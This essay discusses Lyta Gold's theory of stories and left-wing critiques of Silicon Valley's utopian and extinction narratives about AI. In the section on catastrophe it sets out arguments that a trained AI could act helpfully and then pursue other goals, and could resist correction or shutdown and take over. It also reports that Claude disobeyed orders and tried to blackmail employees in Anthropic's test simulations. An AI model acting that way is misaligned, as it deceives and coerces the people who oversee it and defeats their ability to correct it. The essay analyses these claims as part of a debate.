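# Lyta Gold's critique of Silicon Valley's utopian and apocalyptic stories about AI

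## Who is Lyta Gold, and which stories about AI are in dispute?

Lyta Gold is a left-wing American essayist and fiction writer who writes about the politics of storytelling. Her work has appeared in *The New York Times*, *The Baffler* and *Protean*, according to her contributor page at *Jewish Currents*. For more than three years she was managing and amusements editor of *Current Affairs*, a socialist magazine of politics and culture that Nathan J. Robinson and Oren Nimni started in 2015. She lost the job in August 2021, when Robinson, the editor-in-chief, asked her and several colleagues to resign. In Vice's *What Happened at Current Affairs* (2021), the staff said Robinson dismissed them because of their plan for a worker cooperative. In Gawker's *The Implosion at Current Affairs*, Robinson attributed the dismissals to his frustration over flat subscriptions and a lost sense of mission,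 and called his decision horrible. Yasmin Nair's *What Really Happened at Current Affairs* later treated the staff's account as an allegation.

Gold also writes *Lyta's List*, a Substack newsletter of "reviews, recommendations, rants, and pet pics". Reletter's directory page for the newsletter listed 134 issues around the time her first book came out, including one titled "publishing is a fake industry". That book, *Dangerous Fictions: The Fear of Fantasy and the Invention of Reality*, was published in October 2024. According to the summary by its publisher, Soft Skull Press, it argues that a panic about art is mostly a panic about power in disguise.

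People in Silicon Valley tell two stories about artificial intelligence. In one, AI brings vast abundance and solves humanity's main problems. Critics call this belief AI utopianism. In the other, AI may kill everyone. People who take the second story seriously are often called "doomers", usually by opponents.

Both stories start from the "Singularity", according to an essay from the Social Science Research Council. This is the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and their abilities begin to grow rapidly. Optimists expect abundance to follow, while doomers expect ruin. Both stories also refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though companies define it differently. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes, says AGI must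 outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

### The story of abundance

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the first story in a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*. Within a couple of decades, Altman wrote, people will do things that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents". He argues that AI systems have improved predictably as companies gave them more computing power and data. He expects this to continue, and expects cheap machine intelligence to speed up science, medicine and almost everything else now held back by a shortage of human expertise. He therefore calls for more chips and energy, warning that if they stay scarce, AI will end up mostly as a tool for the rich. The hostile blogger darkfutura, in *The Road to AI Utopia, Paved with (Empty) Splendors*, is a little unfair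 in treating the line about magic as nearly the whole essay. In a second essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman forecasts that both intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant in the 2030s.

Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist, tells a more combative version. *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) argues that AI can make "everything we care about better", provided that governments do not overregulate it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published four months later, Andreessen argued that people who slow AI down share the blame for any deaths it would have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". The enemies listed in the manifesto include "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics".

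Altman and Andreessen both pass fairly quickly over how the gains from AI would reach most people, though much of their case depends on it. Cheap intelligence could raise total output enormously and still leave most people with little of it, if the owners of the machines keep the gains. Altman at least treats wide access as something people have to build, while Andreessen expects markets to provide it.

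### The story of catastrophe

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. The best-known source of the argument that AI poses such a risk is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer. Lee Konstantinou recounts in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had declared that in a conflict between humans and their machine successors, "I'm with Them." He later changed his mind. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes its thesis.

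Their argument starts with capability. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine good enough at designing machines improves itself, and the improved version is then better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky long relied on a fast loop of this kind. Soares puts more weight on the simpler possibility that systems will start to work very well in areas far from their training. Either way, people end up alongside something that can plan better than they can.

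Engineers do not write an AI's goals directly; training rewards the system for what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured humans who left descendants and produced a species that invented birth control. Similarly, the taste for sweetness that led our ancestors to useful food now leads people to artificial sweetener. An AI could likewise act helpfully throughout its training and pursue something different once it has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its real preferences to leave no room for us, because most of the things a mind could prefer have nothing to do with happy, healthy people.

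Instrumental convergence is the argument for why people might not be able to fix a mistake in an AI system's goal once it shows. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and nearly any goal goes unmet if someone switches the system off or rewrites it. So a system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, and if it is also more capable than its overseers, it succeeds and they get no second attempt. The system needs no malice to harm people, who are simply in the way or, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

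Konstantinou, who teaches English at the University of Maryland and thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the book, objects to two of these steps. The first objection is that even if the range of possible preferences is vast, we learn little from it about which ones a particular training process will tend to produce. Birth control and sweetener have histories that anyone can follow, so they did not come out of a "cosmic lottery". The second is that the authors move from a system that seeks some power to one that seeks all of it. A person who wants to cross the street doesn't need to conquer the city first, even if that would make crossing slightly easier.

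These objections weaken the book's case for near-certain doom more than its case for worry. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares puts it above 95, estimates that require almost every path to lead there. A much weaker claim would still be alarming. A system whose only goal is to finish its task, and which evades shutdown to do so, is already hard to correct, even if it has no interest in anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite current models as a sign that developers lack full control. In simulations that the AI company Anthropic built to test for danger, its model Claude disobeyed orders and tried to blackmail employees. That is some evidence that AI systems can develop goals their developers didn't intend, but little evidence about whether a future system would go on to take over everything.

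Many people outside Yudkowsky's circle also believe in the danger, though they usually consider it less likely. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In late 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, nearly half saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research, backed by force against data centres that violate it, but someone who puts the risk at 10 percent may well oppose such a ban.

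### Effective altruism and the weight of future people

Much of the money and talent behind this worry came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. It took shape around 2009 among philosophers at Oxford, including Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its early recommendations included bed nets against malaria, for which a donor can estimate the cost of saving one life. Part of the movement then turned to longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the far future and the people who may live then. A person can accept effective altruism without longtermism, or longtermism without effective altruism.

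What longtermism adds is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects. The first will certainly save one million people who are alive today. The second lowers the chance that humanity dies out this century by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive now, so if we count only them, the second project saves on average

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000 \text{ lives,}$$

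and the first project is 125 times better.

The comparison changes if the donor also counts the people who come later. If humanity survives for another 100,000 years, with 100 million births a year (a little below the present rate), 10 trillion people will live who would otherwise never exist. One millionth of 10 trillion is 10 million, so the second project is now worth ten times as much as the first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more extreme version in 2013. He calculated that with at least 10^16 future lives at stake, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

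The arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are disputed. One is the assumption that humanity will last 100,000 years. If it gets through this century but then faces a 1 percent risk of extinction in every later century, it will last about 10,000 years on average. That means one trillion future people, and the two projects tie. The philosopher David Thorstad has made this kind of objection, arguing that the enormous totals require the risk to fall steeply after the present period and stay low, which is a strange assumption if one also thinks technology is making the world more dangerous. The one-in-a-million figure is also uncertain, because nobody can measure a change that small. If the true figure is one in a billion, the second project saves 10,000 lives, far fewer than the first, and if it accidentally raises the risk, the same multiplication makes it a disaster. The calculation also assumes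 that it is a loss when people who could have existed never do. Plenty of philosophers reject that, arguing that a person who never exists has missed nothing.

The case for worrying about AI doesn't need longtermism if the risk is large. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate of the odds, and who thinks a policy would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, expects it to save 80 million people already alive. Longtermism matters most to the case when the probabilities are tiny. So even a successful attack on longtermism barely weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and their opponents have to address its claims about machines.

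### Who tells one story and who tells both

Andreessen holds only the first story. He agrees that AGI is possible and regards the fear of it as the real threat. It is harder to find a prominent person who holds only the second. Yudkowsky, for example, holds both. Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, notes that Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity include perfect health, immortality, and a standard of living that starts at mansions with robotic servants. Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky and Soares still think a safe superintelligence would be good to have one day, perhaps after humans have re-engineered themselves to be clever enough to build it. They believe the present attempt leads to disaster and that the first story could come true only later.

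The heads of the leading AI laboratories tell both utopian and apocalyptic stories about the machines they are building. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". In May 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and has written an essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), about the diseases that AI could cure within a decade.

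A few people accept most of the second story's forecast but don't call it a catastrophe. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), said in 2023 that AI could displace humans and that "we should not resist succession". The young Yudkowsky would have agreed. Such overlaps are one reason the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group the believers under a single acronym, TESCREAL. But the grouping obscures a difference among them. Critics often suspect that the warnings serve the people who give them, and that suspicion fits an executive who sells the product he warns about much better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants governments to shut the product down.

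## What does Gold argue about fiction, technology and AI?

Gold's theory of stories comes from *Dangerous Fictions*, which is about novels, films and games. The publisher's description and the trade press reviews of the book mention neither AI nor Silicon Valley. No text by Gold on AI was available to consult, either from her newsletter or from *Art for the End Times*, the podcast that The Real News Network's *Author Archives* credits her with hosting. Any account of how she would judge Altman or Yudkowsky is therefore inference.

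### Panics about stories

People who want to restrict fiction usually fear that audiences will imitate it. Plato worried that they would copy gods and heroes who behave badly. Gold writes that he saw such tales as "a social license for bad behavior" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). She also notices that the person supposedly at risk is nearly always someone other than the critic. Critics of the first novels thought the books were ruining the young women who enjoyed them, and later moralists made similar complaints about comic books, video games and superhero films. In The Rumpus, Gwen Papp highlights Gold's point that the "vulnerable" readers are often women and children, whom other people already expect to control.

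Gold argues that a panic about art is mostly a panic about power. Her first chapter opens with book bans in Florida, and BUST's *Fiction, Fear, and Fascism* highlights her contrast between some parents' fear of books and their indifference to school shootings. She argues that these parents are really fighting over who their children will become, and that the fight draws attention away from money, access and the slow work of politics. This may explain why such panics get so heated, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, because a parent who wants control over a child can also be right that a book will change that child.

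Gold's second claim is that fiction is much weaker than its enemies think, so their fear of it is mistaken. She also thinks fiction's defenders overestimate its power. She rejects the idea on the left that promoting something the far right dislikes is itself a political act, and according to Publishers Weekly she doubts that literature makes people more empathetic. Fiction, she writes, offers only "the semblance" of political work, because a reader can feel changed while material conditions stay the same. In a passage Eleanor J. Bader quotes in *Book Review :: Dangerous Fictions by Lyta Gold*, Gold uses the example of climate fiction. However good the novel, people still have to dismantle the fossil fuel infrastructure and build something else. Elsewhere in the book, Gold says that an anti-capitalist novel "would just be a novel" and would leave capitalism unaffected.

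That last claim is too strong as a general rule. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to win Americans over to socialism, and its descriptions of Chicago's meatpacking plants helped push Congress to pass a meat inspection law within months. Capitalism survived, as Gold would predict, but the novel did affect it. The case supports a weaker version of her view, that a story has political effects when people with power act on it, and often not the effects its author wanted.

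Gold also thinks fiction affects its readers. She says great writing transforms us "not beyond our own powers and capabilities but into them". Yet according to *Publishers Weekly*, she concludes that the harms people blame on fiction are the fault of bad readers, who will see what they want to see. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because if a great book deserves some credit for its effect on readers, a vile one could presumably deserve some blame.

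The chapters on government and fascism are a harder test of the theory. In the mid-twentieth century the CIA funded writers whose books promoted individualism, self-reliance, democracy and above all capitalism. (BUST says the chapter is about propaganda in the film industry.) Papp finds it hard to refute the idea that Americans still live in the country this propaganda created. If they do, fiction was powerful, but the funding itself proves only that the CIA believed it was, and the agency could have been wrong. The CIA's influence could also have come mainly from its money, which helped decide whose work got made.

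Another chapter deals with gatekeeping among nerds, and a third with fascists, including their love of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gold observes that fascists have always taken art seriously, and suggests that they want everybody to live inside "one huge fantasy story, one flat and evil dream". The danger here comes from people who stop treating a story as fiction and can impose it on everyone else.

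### From novels to forecasts

Fiction changes little by itself, but Gold's book suggests why stories about AI could do so much for the people who tell them. The explanation below is an inference from the book, not one she gives. When Altman forecasts abundant intelligence, he asks his audience to believe him and to build chip factories and power plants, while a novelist asks for neither. The forecast builds nothing by itself, but some of the people who hear it control capital or write laws, and they can act on it. This fits well with Gold's remark that the deeper problem is "simply power itself: who has it and who doesn't."

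The same reasoning also counts against critics of Silicon Valley. Someone who worries that the public will believe stories about the Singularity is worrying about what stories do to other people, a habit Gold finds in censors from Plato onward. In her interview with BUST, she distinguishes wanting a world where everyone can be "equal, happy, and safe" from wanting never to feel unsettled by other people's tastes. By that standard, we should be concerned with who owns the data centres and who pays for their electricity, but not with an engineer's private hope of uploading his mind to a computer.

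Gold's theory is less useful for understanding the apocalyptic story. A panic about a novel is a fear of what readers will do, since a book can't act on its own, whereas Yudkowsky fears what the machine itself will do. Gold writes of the climate, "Only human beings can take political action", and she is right about that, but Yudkowsky argues that people may soon build something else that can act in the world and resist being switched off. Showing that everyone who repeats his warning wants power would not weaken his argument about the machine.

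## How do other left critics explain the promises and the warnings?

Most other left critics who have written directly about Silicon Valley treat its talk of paradise and its talk of extinction as parts of one phenomenon. They disagree about what produces it, and a few think the danger is real.

### Seven movements and their ancestry

In July 2021 Émile Torres, a former longtermist, attacked longtermism in *Current Affairs* as a kind of secular religion that makes the suffering of living people look trivial compared with the trillions of people who might live later. Gold was still the magazine's managing editor, but we can't tell from that whether she agreed.

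Torres and Timnit Gebru later criticised a wider set of ideologies in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024), where they try to explain why people want to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to carry people past their biological limits, and the extropians were an early organised group of them. Singularitarians await a self-improving machine. Cosmists hope that our descendants, many of them digital, will spread through space and remake it. The rationalists are an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky and others. They want to reason better, and many also want to keep a future superintelligence under control.

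Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this bundle to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Eugenicists ranked people by supposed quality and wanted to breed better ones. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanists gave up state control over breeding but kept the aim of producing superior beings. In their view, the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice also survived, so the movement to build AGI produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers evade accountability. Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the warnings come from the same tradition as the promises. These common origins would explain why AI boosters and doomers, who quarrel bitterly, both think superintelligence matters more than almost anything else.

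The paper's remedy is for researchers to work on defined tasks instead of AGI. This advice has a practical basis that doesn't depend on the history. An engineer can list the ways a translation program might fail and test for them, but nobody can write such a list for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

The link from ideology to industry is harder to establish. Globaia notes in its guide to the paper that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these movements, and that not everyone associated with the movements holds all the views. If an engineer has never heard of cosmism, a high salary and an interesting problem explain her work at least as well as ideology does. Gold also distrusts people who would impose one vision on everybody, the "one huge fantasy story" she attributes to fascists. It is unknown whether she would trace Silicon Valley's version to eugenics.

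### What the talk of AGI does for the companies

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on whether anyone in the industry believes the story. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the idea is so vague that nobody can show it will fail, and its promised powers are so great that any present harm looks small. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has used this reasoning to dismiss the climate damage from data centres. He argued that people aren't set up to coordinate against climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. AI Now observes that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work.

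Vagueness is also good for business. Researchers began using the term AGI in 1997 to distinguish general intelligence from the narrow, rule-based "expert systems" of the time. OpenAI later made the term central to its marketing, and its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. As long as AGI seems close and more computing power seems like the way to reach it, investors keep paying for chips, and the few companies that already have them stay ahead. AI Now thinks warnings of extinction have a similar effect because they make the product sound all-powerful and encourage American officials to race to get it before China does.

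AI Now also wrote of "the shallowness of today's AI models" and cited a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This part of its case quickly became dated. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't give a hard problem to Claude. When he does, Claude produces an impressive solution within minutes. AI Now's argument about incentives still holds, because a company can profit from exaggerating what its product can do even if the product works.

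In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, focuses more on authority than on sales. He argues that executives who warn of a catastrophe and present themselves as the people to prevent it gain a claim to decide everyone's future, so he calls the prophecy "a strategy for power". He points out that forecasters have long placed human-level AI a couple of decades away, which is near enough to justify huge investment now and far enough off to postpone any reckoning. Money and researchers then move towards the predicted future, leaving other kinds of AI without support, and this investment brings the forecast closer to being true.

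O'Sullivan's main example is the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired him over doubts about his candour, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that it "was never about saving humanity". The episode shows who held power at OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of what people there believed. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) reports that the board acted out of distrust of Altman rather than immediate concern about safety, and that the firing disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares. Someone could sincerely fear extinction and still want Altman back and the share sale to go ahead.

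O'Sullivan wavers on whether anyone meant to shift attention away from present harms. He calls the shift "neither accidental nor benign", but he also grants that Bostrom and the effective altruists had ideas of some merit, which politics and business then distorted. The account of distortion is easier to defend because it doesn't require a plot, only investors and officials picking out the parts that suit them. O'Sullivan proposes giving workers a say over the algorithms that manage them and putting computing power under public or cooperative ownership. He also suggests that developers prove their systems safe before release and that treaties limit the most dangerous research, two measures that many of the doomers he criticises would support.

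Of these explanations, this one best fits Gold's documented views. She also thinks a fight over stories can hide a fight over money and access, and she names power as the deeper problem, though she was writing about people who fear novels rather than AI.

### Billionaires who read a socialist

Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) treats the AI story as a myth that goes back to the science fiction of the 1930s to 1960s. According to Farrell's review, Becker calls it the "ideology of technological salvation", in which engineers only have to make AI serve human interests and "technology will handle the rest". Becker objects that this ideology ignores physical limits, and he argues that people see their real political choices only once they accept those limits.

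Farrell adds that most believers are probably sincere, and that their belief may even have been productive. He cites Max Weber's theory that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to the hard work and saving that started modern capitalism. Hopes of immortality may likewise have persuaded investors to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative. If so, O'Sullivan is right that the prophecy helps fulfil itself, even when nobody uses it as a strategy.

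Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, focus on Iain M. Banks, a socialist who hated the super-rich. His Culture novels describe a society without poverty or compulsory work, run by superintelligent "Minds" for everyone's benefit. Elon Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and Demis Hassabis considers the series the best picture of a future after AGI. Boucher and McAvan ask what billionaires who oppose unions gain from these novels.

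They find the answer in Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which deceives and sabotages less enlightened civilisations for good ends. Anyone who takes it as a model can accept lost jobs and weakened democracy today as necessary for abundance later. They argue that Banks wrote all this with irony and that his admirers in technology miss it. In *Excession*, the novel Musk named his family office after, the Minds turn out to have failed a test set by a higher civilisation.

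The argument that the executives misread Banks is weaker than it looks. Boucher and McAvan quote them on abundance, the Culture's values and life alongside AI, but largely infer the connection with Special Circumstances themselves. Boucher and McAvan also concede that Banks clearly preferred the Culture to its enemies and that his novels make rule by machines seem normal. His rich admirers may have understood the machines and ignored the socialism.

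Boucher and McAvan use arithmetic to argue that longtermism has "genocidal implications". They take Bostrom's figure of $10^{58}$ possible digital lives and compare it with the roughly $10^{10}$ people who will be alive in the middle of this century:

$$\frac{10^{10}}{10^{58}} = 10^{-48}$$

The fraction is right, but a living person still counts as much as a future one, since each counts once in the total. The problem, as with Bostrom's smaller totals, is multiplying by a probability too small for anyone to check. Any policy that raised the chance of that enormous future by more than $10^{-48}$ would, on average, outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth, so almost any sacrifice could be justified.

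Gold blames bad readers for the harms that people attribute to fiction, and Boucher and McAvan have found some readers who fit that description. Boucher and McAvan think fiction plays an important role in how people act towards an imagined future, although they stop short of saying it determines what Silicon Valley builds. Gold thinks fiction has much less influence. She also writes about fascists' love of Tolkien, whom Boucher and McAvan list among the favourites of Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel, though liking Tolkien proves nothing by itself.

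### The fight over AI art

In 2022 Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture from the image generator Midjourney, which he described as a tool like a paintbrush. In *No Excuses for AI Art*, the painter and fiction writer Hazel Zorn rejects the comparison. A publisher still needs a skilled person to use Photoshop, but an image generator lets the publisher do without that person. Tor Books and Bloomsbury have both put AI-generated covers on bestselling books. Zorn concludes that the technology exists to replace artists, and argues that while automating dangerous factory work might at least free people to paint, automating painting offers workers nothing, "not even in theory".

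In *Artisanal Intelligence*, Pol Clarissou (2023) agrees that employers will use AI to cheapen labour, but argues that artists have chosen a bad defence. Many of them think like small business owners even when they live on contracts from large companies, so they defend their pictures as private property. One campaign to protect "human artists" allied with the Copyright Alliance, whose members include Disney, Netflix and Getty. Corporations like these already use copyright against small artists, and stricter laws would help them. Clarissou wants artists to organise with other workers and bargain over how employers use AI. Clarissou says the Luddites fought for higher wages and an end to child labour as well as for the quality of cloth.

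Both get some of the technology wrong. Zorn describes a generated image as rearranged pieces of existing art, but these models learn statistical patterns and don't normally paste stored pictures together. Clarissou makes the opposite mistake by stating that nobody can recover the training data, but in 2023 researchers extracted near-copies of about a hundred training images from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

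Their practical advice is easier to reconcile. Zorn praises an author who insists on a "no AI art" clause in her contracts, and a union could demand the same for everyone. That would help freelance illustrators less, because they often have no single employer to bargain with. Zorn and Clarissou disagree more deeply about AI art that nobody sells. Clarissou admires hobbyists who turned edited Midjourney images into rugs for a video game, while Zorn regards the public's enjoyment as a side effect that helps train the product. Gold's doubts about art as political action have something in common with Clarissou's impatience with artists who think they are special, but Gold has no documented position on image generators or copyright.

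### A socialist case for fearing extinction

In the 2022 *Current Affairs* article "What Will Artificial Intelligence Do To Us?", Nathan Robinson called worries about superintelligence "silly and a distraction". He worried more about autonomous weapons and artists' livelihoods. Lovely took nearly the opposite position in his *Jacobin* essay, complaining that the left had been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone.

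Lovely accepts that a capable machine might come to treat people as an obstacle, and he adds an economic account of why companies would build it anyway. A company that stops to check its product loses customers to competitors that don't. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, Google declared a "code red" and released its chatbot Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar". The companies collect the profits and leave everybody else to bear much of the risk, as a factory does with its pollution. They most want a worker that never tires or needs a break, and the abilities that would make such a machine profitable would also make it dangerous. Lovely doesn't expect anyone to simply unplug it, since by then it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence.

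Lovely is just as sceptical about the promises. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an interview with This Is Hell!, he says that who receives the abundance from AGI is a political question. OpenAI had pledged to give its nonprofit any returns above a hundred times the original investment, but he points out that no mechanism would ensure the money reached the rest of the world.

Profit explains the haste well, but a socialist state might hurry too. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, and it built nuclear weapons and a secret biological weapons programme from which anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979, killing dozens of people. Lovely's case needs only the more modest claim that private companies have less reason than governments to count the harm they do to others. Critics who distrust effective altruism may also notice that he once volunteered in the movement and received a grant from one of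 its funds, both of which he discloses. Neither fact bears on whether competition makes companies careless. Robinson, for his part, later had Lovely on to discuss why the industry can't regulate itself, in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*

By 2026 the argument had moved towards AI replacing workers. In *Obsolete*, Lovely accuses "a tiny group of people" of trying to make the rest of us obsolete, and Jacobin's review notes that the companies openly admit they want to do away with human labour. The engineer in the review resents that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority, not that Claude solves his problems. His resentment depends on AI that works, so debunking claims about AI would not relieve it. The magazine's answer is to constrain the industry's power.

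Boucher and McAvan are also hostile to the industry, and they find it "highly credible" that a narrowly defined AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2032. Following the Marxist theorist Christian Fuchs, they want to bring the technology under democratic control, not reject it, and they expect it to make mental work cheaper rather than abolish it. They cite Fuchs's figures showing that world employment rose from 2.3 billion people in 1991 to 3.4 billion in 2022 despite decades of automation. The world's population grew by about the same proportion, so the share of people in work hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring about past machines, but none of them could do most intellectual work. Gold insists that only people can take political action, which fits the demand for democratic control, but her documented views don't show whether she thinks AI could kill us.

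## Does the charge of self-serving hype hold up?

People who dismiss Silicon Valley's talk about AI as self-serving hype usually mean that the promises are empty, that the warnings benefit the people who give them, and that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is doing now. Gold's remarks about panics and power, which are about novels, fit only the claim about who benefits. One of these claims can be true when another is false, since a company could sell a product that works extremely well and still exaggerate its dangers.

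### Are the promises empty?

Some of AI's achievements are beyond dispute, so its abilities can no longer be dismissed as mostly marketing. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and chemists who know the shape can design medicines to fit it. Biologists had been trying to predict these shapes for about 50 years when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, largely solved the problem with AlphaFold in 2020. Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that the project's first leader had thought such accuracy impossible. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. General-purpose systems have become useful too, as the engineer in *Jacobin* found when Claude solved his hard problem.

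Ability alone doesn't create abundance, though. Knowing a protein's shape can speed up the search for a drug, but the drug still has to pass trials, and somebody has to make it at a price that patients or governments can pay. Wages may also lag behind output. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays workers 60 of them. If AI doubles output to 200 but the workers' share falls from 60 percent to 30, they still get 60, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 140. Something milder happened in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent.

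Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the counts miss firms that stop hiring beginners.

Some of AI's benefits are already free. For example, any researcher can use the public database where DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures. Altman promises wild abundance in the 2030s, so it's too early to call that promise broken. But a better model won't fulfil it unless institutions pass the gains on.

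### How warnings helped to build the industry

The history of DeepMind is the best evidence that warnings about AI have helped the people who build it. Konstantinou writes that Shane Legg, one of its founders, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing a talk by Yudkowsky. In 2010 Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at a conference that Yudkowsky organised, and Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who was also helping to fund Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis had prepared for a year and won Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time). Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that this bought half the company and that nobody else was "crazy enough" to invest.

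The same fear led to more companies. Hassabis told Elon Musk that a colony on Mars would be no refuge if superintelligent machines followed people there, and Musk soon bought a stake in DeepMind. Google then bought the company for about $650 million. Musk had quarrelled with Google's Larry Page over whether AI would destroy humanity, and in 2015 he and Altman set up OpenAI as a rival to Google. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI because they found it too commercial, and started Anthropic in 2021. Altman once joked that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

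DeepMind's founders did try to act on their fears. They made Google promise to keep their technology out of military use and to put any AGI under an independent board. In *Book Review*, the blogger millicosm calls that plan a complete failure because the board no longer exists and Google sells military technology to the government.

This shows that the warnings had a useful side effect for the industry, but not that Yudkowsky meant them as a sales pitch. He has since asked governments to close the industry down. People also tend to exaggerate the story. In a forum comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, someone who is evidently Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety work, corrects the claim in the title. He writes that his fund missed the first round and ended up with about 1 percent. Thiel has turned against Yudkowsky, an old acquaintance. In a lecture that Gizmodo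 reported, Thiel suggested that the Antichrist of this century would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

The critic Gary Marcus makes a version of the charge that doesn't assume a bad motive. Konstantinou quotes his warning that Yudkowsky and Soares are probably helping the technology companies "by accidentally hyping their wares". That describes 2010 well, when almost no one but believers in superintelligence would fund AGI research, but it fits the boom after 2022 less well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made more people worry about where AI was heading. Investors could see ChatGPT gain 100 million users, so they didn't need predictions of superintelligence to persuade them.

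### Anthropic's calls for a slower pace

Anthropic is the obvious current example for anyone who suspects a self-serving motive. In June 2026 it called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in building new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In September its chief executive, Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan for regulating the industry.

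Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and is willing to suppose his concern is genuine. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares to the public. If every laboratory slows down together, the leader stays in front. Rules that require expensive testing also burden small companies more than large ones. On the other hand, a company that talks of a $30 trillion market is counting on enormous growth, which a real pause would delay. Anthropic's shareholders would probably do best if the company talked about slowing down but carried on.

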